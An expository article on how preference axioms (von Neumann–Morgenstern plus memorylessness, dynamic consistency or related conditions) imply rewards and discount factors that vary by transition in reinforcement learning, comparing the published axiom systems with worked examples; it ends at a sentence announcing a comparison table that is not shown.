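# Discount factors that vary by state and transition: what preference axioms imply for reinforcement learning

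## What is a discount factor, and how could preferences determine one?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, so it needs a rule for weighing later rewards against earlier ones. The usual rule is to multiply a reward by a fixed number between 0 and 1, the discount factor γ (gamma), once for every step of delay. Several theorems, most of them recent, derive the discount factor from preferences instead of assuming it, and the result can differ from one step to the next.

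### Decision processes and returns

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a, s′) for each such step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. For a robot in a maze, the states are the cells and the actions are the four compass directions. If the floor is slippery, the robot might move in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise stay put. The reward could be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step.

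A transition is one such step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or the probabilities of choosing among several. Once the policy and the starting state are fixed, every possible trajectory has a definite probability.

The return of a trajectory is its discounted total of rewards. For rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on,

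G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) still defines the control problem this way.

Suppose the reward is 1 at every step, forever, and γ = 0.9. Then the discounted return is G = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …. The terms after the first add up to 0.9G, so G = 1 + 0.9G, which gives G = 10. About 6.5 of that 10 comes from the first ten steps. At γ = 0.99, the total would be 100.

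The same trick works for any sequence of rewards:

return from now = reward now + γ × (return from the next step on)

This recursive form will matter more than the long sum because it shows how a single transition affects a return. The transition adds one number and multiplies everything that comes afterwards by another.

### Why the discount is usually constant

Practitioners divide tasks into episodic and continuing ones. An episodic task ends, for example when a player wins a game or a robot escapes a maze, and the agent then returns to a starting state for another run. Each run has finitely many rewards, so γ can be 1 and the return is their plain sum. A continuing task, such as controlling a chemical plant for years, has no natural end. For these tasks, practitioners usually set γ to a constant below 1 "to ensure a finite total reward" (White, 2016, *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement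 Learning*).

Some tasks fit either description. In pole balancing, a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. We can treat each attempt as an episode with reward 1 per step and γ = 1, so that the return is the number of steps before the pole falls. We can also treat the attempts as one continuing task, with reward −1 at each fall, 0 otherwise, and γ below 1. A fall after K uneventful steps then contributes −γᴷ, which gets closer to zero as K grows. Keeping the pole up longer increases the return in both versions, although their rewards and discounts differ.

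The first argument for a constant γ below 1 is that it keeps returns finite when rewards are bounded. Without discounting, an agent that earns 1 per step forever and an agent that earns 2 both have an infinite return, so comparing their returns can't show which did better. At γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 20. In general, if every reward has absolute value at most R, every return has absolute value at most R/(1 − γ).

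Discounting also helps prove that algorithms converge. Many algorithms estimate each state's value, meaning the expected return from that state, and improve the estimates by applying the recursion above repeatedly. When the transition probabilities are known, each full sweep over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce it to less than one percent of its initial size. Rawat credits dynamic programming, the family of methods that compute with known probabilities, with this geometric rate, and contrasts it with the slower guarantees for learning from samples. At γ = 1 this argument fails, and a proof has to use the fact that episodes end. White notes that episodic and continuing problems have typically needed different convergence proofs and different specifications of the algorithms.

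Convenience is the remaining reason. A constant is one number to set, and it makes the algebra short.

These reasons are sound, but they don't concern what anyone wants the agent to do, even though γ affects which behavior counts as best. In the maze with reward 1 at the exit, γ = 1 gives every successful run a return of 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot has no incentive to hurry. At γ = 0.99, an escape on the tenth step is worth about 0.91 and an escape on the hundredth about 0.37. Choosing 0.99 to make an algorithm converge therefore also sets how much speed is worth.

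In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) objects that nobody had established that a fixed discount suits general use, such as modeling human preferences. Researchers have historically used constant discounting for practical reasons, and it works well for a game with a clear objective. The model itself was first developed for specific problems. The decision process in Richard Bellman's classic 1957 study, for example, came from a problem about replacing equipment.

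### Preferences over lotteries

Deriving a discount factor requires a starting point that does not already include one. Decision theory starts from preferences, which rank outcomes from worse to better. A ranking alone is not enough, because it leaves out how strongly one outcome is preferred to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone choosing a holiday who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The ranking is the same whether this person finds Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

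We can solve this by asking about lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose a ticket wins a trip to Cardiff with some probability and a trip to Amsterdam otherwise. We raise the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the ticket and a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and we can assign the trips numbers, called utilities, of u(Amsterdam) = 0, u(Bangkok) = 0.75 and u(Cardiff) = 1.

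This procedure takes for granted that people value a lottery at its average utility. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences justify that step. Four conditions suffice, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. For any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: either L is at least as good as M, or M is at least as good as L, or both, in which case the agent is indifferent.
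- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportions (for any chance of N short of certainty).
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M and M at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

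Their theorem is that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that

L is at least as good as M ⇔ the expected value of u under L is at least its expected value under M.

The function u is also unique up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that another function represents the same preferences in this way exactly when it equals au + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

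Of the axioms, independence faces the most famous objection, a paradox that the French economist Maurice Allais put forward in 1953. It involves two choices, each based on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many of the same people now choose the lottery with the $2,500 prize. The second choice is the first with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so switching violates independence, and no utility function fits both answers. Some people also doubt continuity, and many say that no chance of death is small enough to accept for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies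 that they would presumably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

The derivations of a discount factor assume that an agent's preferences satisfy the classic axioms of expected utility. Pitis declines to argue for most of these axioms because decision theorists have already debated them at length. An agent with Allais's pattern of preferences has no expected-utility function, so the derivations don't apply to it.

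### What an affine change leaves alone

The whole derivation of the discount depends on the uniqueness clause in the theorem. The table below gives the holiday utilities on the original scale u and on the scales 3u + 2 and u². The last row is a lottery, so its entries are expected values.

| Option | u | 3u + 2 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.5625 |
| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 1 |
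| 60% Cardiff, 40% Amsterdam | 0.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 |

All three scales rank the cities in the same order. Bangkok also ranks above the lottery on the first two, by 0.75 to 0.6 and by 4.25 to 3.8, but below it on the squared scale. So squaring preserves the ranking of guaranteed outcomes but not the ranking of lotteries, while 3u + 2 preserves both. Because probabilities add up to one, the expected value of 3u + 2 is always three times the expected value of u, plus 2, so the option with the higher expected u also has the higher expected 3u + 2.

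The converse, which we will need later, is that two expected-utility functions that rank all lotteries the same way can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Suppose another function v also values lotteries at their average and ranks them as u does, with v(Amsterdam) = 2 and v(Cardiff) = 5. Bangkok is exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so those two values fix v(Bangkok) at ¼ × 2 + ¾ × 5 = 4.25.

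This freedom applies only to the utility of whole outcomes, not to the reward of each step. Adding 2 to the utility of every trajectory changes no preference, but adding it to the reward of every step in the undiscounted maze would reward the robot for staying inside.

### Starting from trajectories

When the outcomes are trajectories, a policy in an environment defines a lottery over them, because it produces each trajectory with some probability. Preferences over such lotteries therefore rank policies. We can then ask which discount follows from preferences over trajectories if we don't assume one in advance.

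The four axioms alone do not determine a discount factor. They yield one utility per trajectory, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) observe in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that they treat each trajectory as an entirely separate item. Two trajectories that differ only in their first step need not have related utilities. With two actions available at each of twenty steps, there are more than a million action sequences to value, and the best action in a given state may depend on how the agent got there. Such a utility can always be split into rewards by crediting each transition with the change in utility it brings. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) mention this construction in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, but note that the reward then depends on the entire history and that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

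To determine a discount factor, we also need a condition that connects preferences at one moment with those at the next, for example that a shared past never changes which of two futures is better. Each transition then has its own reward and its own discount factor, which multiplies the utility of everything after it. A constant γ is the special case in which all these discount factors are equal, which consistency over time does not require.

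White had already proposed returns of this shape, for practical reasons and without axioms, so that one formalism could cover episodic and continuing tasks. If γ(t) is the discount attached to transition t, the return becomes

G = r₁ + γ(t₁)r₂ + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r₃ + …

If the first two transitions have discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, the third reward is multiplied by 0.45. Pitis justified varying discounts with axioms about preferences over pairs of a starting state and the policy followed from it, and presented the result as a normative argument for a slight generalization of White's proposal. Economists had found similar recursions decades earlier, mostly for streams of income or consumption. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh worked with finite trajectories and needed only one axiom beyond the classic four. They had to replace that axiom with a stronger one to get an undiscounted sum. Bowling and colleagues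 were studying the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals amount to maximizing expected cumulative reward, and proved their version of the result for sequences of observations and actions in environments that need not be Markov.

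## Why does consistency over time give each transition its own discount?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one condition to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It concerns two possible futures that follow the same past. If τ is a trajectory that starts where the transition t ends, then t·τ is the trajectory that begins with t and continues with τ. If L is a lottery over such trajectories, then t·L is the same lottery with t placed in front of each trajectory, so t happens for certain and the rest is drawn from L. The symbol ε stands for the empty trajectory, in which nothing happens.

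### Memorylessness

Suppose a traveler can reach a junction by a northern or a southern road, and from there continue by train or by bus. The four axioms allow her to prefer the train if she came from the north and the bus if she came from the south. To choose well at the junction, she would then have to remember her route, even though the route has no effect on what the train or the bus will do. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a similar fork as their running example. They find it reasonable that the present state, which is enough for predicting the future in a Markov environment, should also be enough for comparing futures. Their axiom, memorylessness, applies to every state s, every trajectory τ that ends in s, and all lotteries L and M that start from s:

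τ·L is at least as good as τ·M ⇔ L is at least as good as M.

The past can still matter a lot. A beautiful northern road can make every trajectory that includes it better, and the axiom doesn't determine how "north, then bus" compares with "south, then train". It only prevents the road from reversing the ranking of train and bus. This is a form of consistency over time. If the traveler plans to take the train from the junction, she still prefers it when she gets there.

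Some ordinary preferences violate the axiom. Someone who likes variety wants fish for dinner after meat for lunch, and meat after fish. If the state records only the time of day, her ranking of the dinners from the same state depends on what she had for lunch. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more information from the past to the state. If the state also records lunch, the two lunches lead to different states and her preferences no longer violate the axiom, but the set of states is larger.

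The idea goes back to 1960, when the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed a condition called stationarity for guaranteed streams of consumption. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (Bastianello and Faro, 2019) illustrates it with a PhD candidate who is indifferent between job offers from two universities that pay different monthly salaries. A new law then moves the start of the academic year from September to October and makes every university pay new professors the same compensation in September. Under stationarity the candidate is still indifferent, because both salary streams now start a month later, after the same September payment.

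### From a shared ranking to two numbers

Memorylessness concerns only rankings, but together with the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, it determines how a transition can affect utility.

The theorem provides a utility function u, and by adding a constant we can make u(ε) = 0. Now take a single transition t and define a second function v, which gives each future the utility it has when t comes first:

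v(L) = u(t·L).

This v also values lotteries at their average. If L is a coin toss between two futures, then t·L is a coin toss between the same two futures with t in front, so v(L) is the average of their two values. By memorylessness, v also ranks the lotteries that start where t ends exactly as u does. Two expected-utility functions with the same ranking can differ only by a positive multiplier and an added constant. Therefore

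u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L), with m(t) > 0.

Setting L = ε gives r(t) = u(t), so the constant r(t) is the reward, the utility of the transition on its own. The multiplier m(t) is the discount on everything that comes after t.

Suppose the owner of a bakery cares only about how much money she makes on average. She can expand the business (L), which would earn her 10 (in thousands of dollars), or carry on as before (M), which would earn her 4. Let t be the sale of half the bakery for 1, so r(t) = 1. From then on she receives half of whatever the bakery earns, so m(t) = 0.5. Expanding after the sale is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, and carrying on is worth 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Expanding is still the better plan, but the sale reduces its advantage from 6 to 3.

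We can also get the 3 without knowing about the half share, just as we found the value of the trip to Bangkok. Carrying on is exactly as good as a 40% chance of expanding and a 60% chance of nothing, and by memorylessness this is still true when the sale comes first. Since the sale followed by expanding is worth 6 and the sale alone is worth 1, the sale followed by carrying on is worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3.

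This argument depends on lotteries. If the owner ranked only guaranteed futures, the values after the sale could be 1, 5.9 and 6 instead of 1, 3 and 6, because the order would be the same. In *Stationary Cardinal Utility* (2015), Kochov points out that the same freedom exists in Koopmans's original setting, where stationarity implies only that the utility of a stream is some increasing function of the utility of its continuation. That function can have almost any shape and can vary with current consumption. Extending stationarity to uncertain streams forces the function to be a straight line, so only its intercept and slope can vary with current consumption.

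### The theorem and its uniqueness clause

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state the result for lotteries over finite trajectories. Preferences satisfy the four axioms and memorylessness if and only if there are a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) for each transition such that the function defined by

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

represents the preferences and values every lottery at its average.

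The rewards are unique up to one positive scale factor that all transitions share. We could measure the bakery's money in dollars instead of thousands, which would multiply every reward by 1,000 and leave every multiplier as it was. We can no longer add a constant to u, as the original theorem allowed, because u(ε) = 0 fixes the zero point. (The authors treat stopping in one state as the same outcome as stopping in any other, so this zero holds everywhere.)

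Each multiplier m(t) is unique unless every future τ that can follow t is exactly as good as ε. In that case, u(τ) is 0 for every such future, so m(t) can be any positive number. This happens, for example, when t can be followed only by waiting in a state where nothing matters to the agent.

The converse half of the theorem is easy to check. Placing the same transition in front of two lotteries multiplies both utilities by the same positive number and adds the same reward, so it can't change their order. A longer past repeats this step for each transition, so it can't change the order either.

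An environment with such rewards and multipliers is called an affine-reward Markov decision process. Describing preferences this way takes far fewer numbers than assigning a separate utility to each trajectory. With five states and two actions whose effects are certain, there are ten transitions, each with a reward and a multiplier, so twenty numbers determine the utility of trajectories of any length.

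Epstein had used the same argument for streams of consumption nearly forty years earlier, in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (1983). His utility has the form U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c)U(y), where c is consumption in the first period, y is the rest of the stream, and the discount B(c) can vary with c. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) still uses this form. It starts with a reward and a discount for each state-action pair, derived from expected utility and dynamic consistency, and builds a theory of randomized choice on them.

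### What the multiplier measures

To isolate the multiplier, compare two futures of different utility with and without t in front. The reward cancels:

m(t) = (u(t·L) − u(t·M)) / (u(L) − u(M)).

For the bakery this is (6 − 3)/(10 − 4) = 0.5. The choice between expanding and carrying on makes a difference of 6 before the sale and 3 after it. The multiplier is the fraction of this difference that remains after the transition.

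The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the utilities. If we replace each utility u with 3u + 2, the four values become 20, 11, 32 and 14, and the ratio is 9/18, which is still 0.5. Every utility function for these preferences gives the same ratio, so the preferences determine the multiplier. Bowling and colleagues show that the ratio can be written as an indifference between two lotteries, without using utilities.

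Now let t′ be a year in which the owner keeps the whole bakery and breaks even. Then r(t′) = 0, and m(t′) = 1 because she still receives everything the bakery earns later. Nothing in the argument connects this 1 with the 0.5 for the sale, because we apply the uniqueness clause to t and t′ separately and get a pair of constants for each. Memorylessness applies to the preference between t·L and t·M, and to the preference between t′·L and t′·M, but it doesn't restrict how much the choice between L and M matters after t compared with after t′.

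No proof from the same axioms can connect the multipliers of different transitions. By the converse half of the theorem, we can choose any positive multiplier for each transition, together with any rewards, and the resulting preferences satisfy all five axioms. A constant multiplier is one such choice, but we need a further assumption to require it.

### Two transitions in a row

Suppose t₁ comes first, then t₂, and then a lottery L. Applying the rule twice gives

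u(t₁·t₂·L) = r₁ + m₁(r₂ + m₂u(L)) = (r₁ + m₁r₂) + m₁m₂u(L).

The pair therefore acts as a single transition with reward r₁ + m₁r₂ and multiplier m₁m₂. Let t₁ be the sale of half the bakery, and let t₂ be a later sale of a fifth of the owner's remaining share. If she owned the whole bakery, the second sale would bring in 3 and leave her four fifths of later earnings, so r₂ = 3 and m₂ = 0.8. Since she owns only half, it brings in 1.5. Together, the two sales have reward 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 and multiplier 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so if the future after them is worth 10, the total value is 2.5 + 0.4 × 10 = 6.5. In the opposite order, the multiplier is still 0.4, but the reward is 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. The order affects the reward because whichever sale comes first reduces what the owner gets from the other.

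Repeating the step for a whole past τ gives

u(τ·L) = u(τ) + m(τ)u(L),

where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers along τ. Under a constant γ this product is γⁿ after n transitions, so it depends only on how many there were. In general it depends on which transitions they were. Two bakery owners with the same number of years behind them can have very different stakes in the next one.

The formula is also why the traveler can forget her route. An agent that arrives in a state after τ wants to maximize u(τ) + m(τ)u(L) over the futures it can bring about. It can't change u(τ), and m(τ) is positive, so it only needs to maximize u(L), the expected utility from that state on. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, if the utilities of infinite trajectories converge.

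### Additivity removes the multiplier altogether

Ordinary undiscounted reward corresponds to m(t) = 1 for every transition. To get it, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two pasts that end in the same state, let L and M be lotteries that start there, let N and K be any other lotteries, and let p be a probability. Then

τ₁·L with probability p, otherwise N, is at least as good as τ₁·M with probability p, otherwise K

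⇔ τ₂·L with probability p, otherwise N, is at least as good as τ₂·M with probability p, otherwise K.

Memorylessness is the case in which τ₂ is empty and N equals K, since independence then lets us remove the shared part. Additivity is stronger because N and K can differ. Suppose L is better than M but N is worse than K. The choice then depends on whether the advantage of L over M outweighs the disadvantage of N against K. Additivity requires the same choice after every past, so the advantage of L over M must be as large after t as after no past, and m(t) = 1.

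The proof makes this exact with a trivial indifference. A coin toss between τ and nothing is as good as a coin toss between nothing and τ. Additivity lets us put t in front of the first item on each side. The result is that a coin toss between t·τ and nothing is as good as a coin toss between t and τ. In utilities,

½(r(t) + m(t)u(τ)) = ½r(t) + ½u(τ),

so m(t)u(τ) = u(τ), and m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not zero.

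The bakery owner's preferences fail this test. Here t is the sale and τ is the expansion. A 50% chance of the sale followed by the expansion, and otherwise nothing, is worth 3 to her. A 50% chance of the sale alone, and otherwise the expansion as full owner, is worth 5.5. She is right to prefer the second, because in it the sale never reduces her profits from the expansion.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh admit that additivity is hard to interpret and offer a consequence of it that is easier to check. Joining the better of two first parts to the better of two second parts must give a better trajectory than joining the two worse parts. The owner's preferences violate this condition too. Taken alone, selling half (worth 1) is better than a year that breaks even (worth 0), but when expansion follows, the sale is worth 6 and the break-even year is worth 10.

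Additivity excludes even the usual constant discount. If γ = 0.9 for every transition, moving a good future one step later reduces its value by a tenth, and the two coin tosses above are no longer equally good. A constant discount can still appear in an additive model if the environment has a fixed chance of ending after each transition. A 10% chance reduces expected later rewards exactly as γ = 0.9 would. The 0.9 then describes the environment, and the agent's preferences over trajectories contain no discount.

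### The exchange condition behind a constant discount

A constant discount other than 1 thus needs an assumption that adds less than additivity does. We can find it by asking which comparison reveals a difference between m(t) and m(t′). Take two transitions, t and t′, and two futures, A and X, and suppose that either future may follow either transition. The condition is

an even chance of t·A or t′·X is exactly as good as an even chance of t′·A or t·X.

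Each transition happens with probability one half on both sides, and so does each future. Only the pairing differs. In utilities the condition becomes

r(t) + m(t)u(A) + r(t′) + m(t′)u(X) = r(t′) + m(t′)u(A) + r(t) + m(t)u(X).

The rewards cancel, which leaves

(m(t) − m(t′))(u(A) − u(X)) = 0.

If A and X have different utilities, then m(t) = m(t′). If any trajectory can follow any transition, the same argument applies to every pair of transitions, so m is constant. Conversely, a constant m satisfies the condition for every pair.

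For the bakery, the four combinations have these utilities:

| | Expand | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Sell half first | 6 | 3 |
| Keep everything and break even first | 10 | 4 |

The exchange condition requires the two diagonals to have the same average, but one averages (6 + 4)/2 = 5 and the other (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5. The owner prefers the second lottery, in which she has sold half the bakery when it carries on as before and owns all of it when it expands.

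Bowling and colleagues prove the same indifference as a lemma for the case where every discount is 1. Their proof also works for any other shared value, because it only requires that t and t′ scale the gap between A and X by the same factor. The condition therefore implies that the discount is constant but doesn't determine its value.

An appendix by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh gives an exchange condition for pasts of any length, which they credit to a 1976 chapter by R. F. Meyer. They note that, together with memorylessness, it can replace additivity. This is because any past can be exchanged with the empty past, which has multiplier 1, so every past must have multiplier 1. If we allow exchanges only between pasts of equal length n, any constant γ satisfies the condition, since both pasts have multiplier γⁿ.

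When the environment has states, two transitions can precede the same future only if they end in the same state. The condition as stated therefore equates multipliers only among transitions that end in the same state, and the discount could still differ from one end state to another. To rule that out, we would have to extend the exchange to equally good futures that start from different states, wherever such futures exist.

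### Does consistency support the exchange condition?

Consistency over time gives no reason to accept the exchange condition. When an agent reaches some point and looks ahead, all the futures it can choose among share the same past, and memorylessness keeps their ranking in line with its earlier plan. The exchange condition compares lotteries in which different pasts lead to different futures. An agent that violates it prefers one pairing of pasts and futures before the coin lands. Afterwards, only one of the pasts has happened, and the agent ranks the remaining futures as it always did, so it never wants to undo an earlier choice.

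What the condition does require is indifference to whether good early outcomes go together with good later ones. Bastianello and Faro give an example in which indifference seems doubtful. A firm must invest in solar or carbon technology before an election that either party is equally likely to win. Under one party solar earns a subsidy of 10, and under the other carbon does, so the manager is indifferent. Then the government postpones the subsidy by a year, and the party that favors carbon promises all firms a tax cut worth 7 in the first year. The investments now pay as follows:

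| | Solar party wins | Carbon party wins |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 0, then 10 | 7, then 0 |
| Carbon | 0, then 0 | 7, then 10 |

Solar gives the firm one good year whoever wins, while carbon gives it either two good years or none. A prudent manager may well prefer solar, even though each year's payoffs, taken separately, have the same odds under both investments.

This is an exchange of the kind above, with "0 this year" and "7 this year" as the transitions and 10 and 0 as the futures. If the payoffs are utilities and the discount is a constant 0.9, both investments are worth 8. If the discount is instead 0.9 after a year without income but 0.6 after a year with the tax cut, solar is still worth 8 but carbon is worth only 6.5. Bastianello and Faro explain the preference by keeping the discount constant and letting the manager be averse to uncertainty in a way that ordinary probabilities can't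 express. As Kochov notes, a discount that falls as consumption rises leads to similar hedging within expected utility, which makes the two explanations hard to distinguish by observing behavior.

Memorylessness makes the ranking of futures independent of the past. Epstein adds nearly the reverse assumption, that the ranking of lotteries over the first two periods doesn't depend on what the person consumes later. Given his other assumptions, this holds exactly when the discount is a single constant rather than one that varies. He grants that the assumption may look like a mild addition but calls the difference it makes "severe", and he observes that additive utility "imposes indifference to correlation". Consistency over time supports memorylessness but not this added assumption, however appealing the symmetry may be, because an agent never chooses its past from the future.

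Two periods are also the minimum needed to rule out a varying discount. If the assumption covers only lotteries over the first period, the discount can vary as long as it is a linear function of the reward. For example, suppose the discount is m = 0.9 − 0.01r and the later utility is 10. The total is then r + 10(0.9 − 0.01r) = 9 + 0.9r, which ranks first-period lotteries by their average reward, just as they would be ranked if there were no future.

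A constant discount can be justified on grounds outside the axioms. Bastianello and Faro give the example of a firm that discounts at the interest rate. At 5% a year, money due in a year is worth 1/1.05, or about 0.95, of the same sum today, regardless of how the firm performed in the past year. They find constant discounting less compelling for other decision makers, who may have no such market rate to use.

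## How do the published axiom systems differ?

Three axiom systems in reinforcement learning lead to the recursion with a separate reward and discount for each step. Pitis rejected trajectories as a starting point. Three years later, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh started from lotteries over finite trajectories. Bowling and colleagues later used trajectories too, but left out the environment. These choices affect which discounts each theorem allows and how the theory handles tasks that never end.

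### Trajectories, policies or prospects

Pitis objects to preferences over bare trajectories because a trajectory's uncertainty is already resolved. Suppose one driver overtakes a truck on a blind bend, meets no oncoming traffic and gets home five minutes early, while another stays behind the truck. The first drive is better if we judge by what happened, but worse if we judge by what could have happened. Anyone comparing the two drives must decide whether to count a crash that didn't occur, and must guess how the driver would have coped with oncoming traffic. Without a fixed answer, the same person could prefer the first drive to the second and also the second to the first.

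Bare policies have a different problem, because the better policy may depend on where the agent is. In a maze whose east and west halves are not connected, one policy can be better in the east and another in the west.

Pitis therefore defines preferences over prospects. A prospect (s, Π) is a starting state s together with the policy Π that the agent follows from there. The policy may depend on everything that has happened since the start. A prospect represents a whole random process, including the possible crash and its probability.

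The objection to trajectories is weaker once we allow lotteries over them. A policy of overtaking on blind bends produces some crashes, and in both of the other systems those crashes affect how the policy ranks. But neither system can represent someone who values a safe arrival less because it was lucky. A designer can penalize the overtaking itself, since trajectories include actions, but the penalty can't depend on the probability of a crash unless that probability can be determined from the trajectory.

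The problem is more serious for fragments of trajectories, which some training methods ask people to compare. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models a person as judging each fragment by the reward within it plus the value of the state where it ends. That value depends on what the person believes will happen next, so two people with the same goals can rank the same fragments differently.

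### Pitis's seven axioms

Pitis first assumes that preferences over prospects don't depend on the time or on what happened before the starting state, which he calls Markov preference. The diner who wants fish after meat violates this assumption unless the state records what the diner had for lunch. Pitis describes a general way to add such information by treating two histories as the same state when they end in the same original state and lead to the same ranking of policies. This can require uncountably many states even when the original environment has finitely many. He also defends the assumption as a design constraint, because typical agents, such as the DQN program that learned to play Atari games, are restricted in this way.

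The first four axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, applied to lotteries over prospects. For the other three, let aΠ be the policy that takes action a and then follows Π, and let T(s, a) be the lottery over next states after action a in state s.

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: if Π and Ω generate the same random process from s, the agent is indifferent between (s, Π) and (s, Ω).
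- Dynamic consistency: (s, aΠ) is better than (s, aΩ) exactly when (T(s, a), Π) is better than (T(s, a), Ω).
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows Π for n steps and then switches to Ω, the utility of doing so approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows.

The irrelevance axiom means that a robot in the east half of the maze can ignore what its policy would do in the west half. The axiom rules out a goal that Abel and others (2021) used as a counterexample to Markov rewards, in which a policy is acceptable only if it would act correctly in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule out the same goal by comparing policies only through the histories they produce. The axiom is almost a matter of definition, and *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) builds it in by redefining a prospect as the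 random process itself.

Horizon continuity rules out preferences in which the distant future never stops mattering. For example, a smoker might assign utility 1 to quitting after n years, however large n is, and utility 0 to never quitting. These preferences violate horizon continuity because the utility of quitting stays at 1 as n grows, instead of approaching the utility of never quitting.

### The generalized Bellman relation

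From these axioms Pitis derives his Theorem 3. There are a reward R(s, a) and a positive discount Γ(s, a) for every state and action such that

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)],

where E is the average over the next state s′. The proof is the affine argument again, with dynamic consistency in place of memorylessness. Horizon continuity isn't needed for this step. Pitis uses it to show that if an optimal policy exists, there is one that depends only on the current state. It also requires long-run discounting, though single discounts may exceed 1.

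Pitis's discount depends on the state and the action, while Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's multiplier can also depend on the next state. They differ because the axioms concern plans compared at different times. Pitis compares plans after the action but before the agent learns the next state. Suppose an action has reward 0 and leads with equal probability to z₁, with discount 0.9, or to z₂, with discount 0.1. Plan Π is worth 4 from z₁ and 10 from z₂, and plan Ω is worth 6 from z₁ and 4 from z₂.

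Before the action, Π is worth ½(0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) = 2.3 and Ω is worth ½(0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4) = 2.9. After the action, Π averages 7 and Ω averages 5, so the ranking reverses. Dynamic consistency forbids this reversal, but memorylessness allows it because it applies only to comparisons between futures that start in the same state. The reversal does no harm if the agent observes its new state before acting again, because the best plan, judged either before or after the action, is then to follow Ω from z₁ and Π from z₂.

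### Goals without an environment

Bowling and colleagues define a history as a finite sequence of observations and actions, and a transition t as one observation together with the action that follows it. The observations needn't reveal the state of the environment, and the preferences don't refer to transition probabilities. A goal determines which histories are desirable, and the environment limits which ones a policy can bring about, so the same reward and discount apply in any environment with those observations and actions. However, the preferences must rank every combination of transitions, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible.

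Their additional axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference, expresses the size of a preference without using utilities. Suppose A is better than B by α times as much as C is better than D:

u(A) − u(B) = α(u(C) − u(D)).

If we move the negative terms to the other side and divide by 1 + α, the coefficients on each side become probabilities that add up to one:

1/(1 + α) u(A) + α/(1 + α) u(D) = 1/(1 + α) u(B) + α/(1 + α) u(C).

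Each side is the expected utility of a lottery, so the equation says that the agent is indifferent between two lotteries. Now suppose the larger comparison is between futures L and M, and the smaller one is between the same futures with t in front. The multiple is γ(t), and the axiom requires, for all L and M, that

t·L with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise M, is exactly as good as

t·M with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), otherwise L.

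We can check this for the sale of half the bakery, where γ(t) = 0.5 and the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. Expanding is worth 10, or 6 if the sale comes first. Carrying on is worth 4, or 3 if the sale comes first. The first lottery is worth ⅔ × 6 + ⅓ × 4 = 5⅓, and the second is worth ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 10 = 5⅓. No other value of γ(t) would make the owner indifferent.

Theorem 4.1 states that preferences satisfy the four classic axioms and Temporal γ-Indifference if and only if they have an expected-utility function of the form that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived, now with a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1:

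u(ε) = 0 and u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. The discount γ is the function named in the axiom.

The table compares the three systems.

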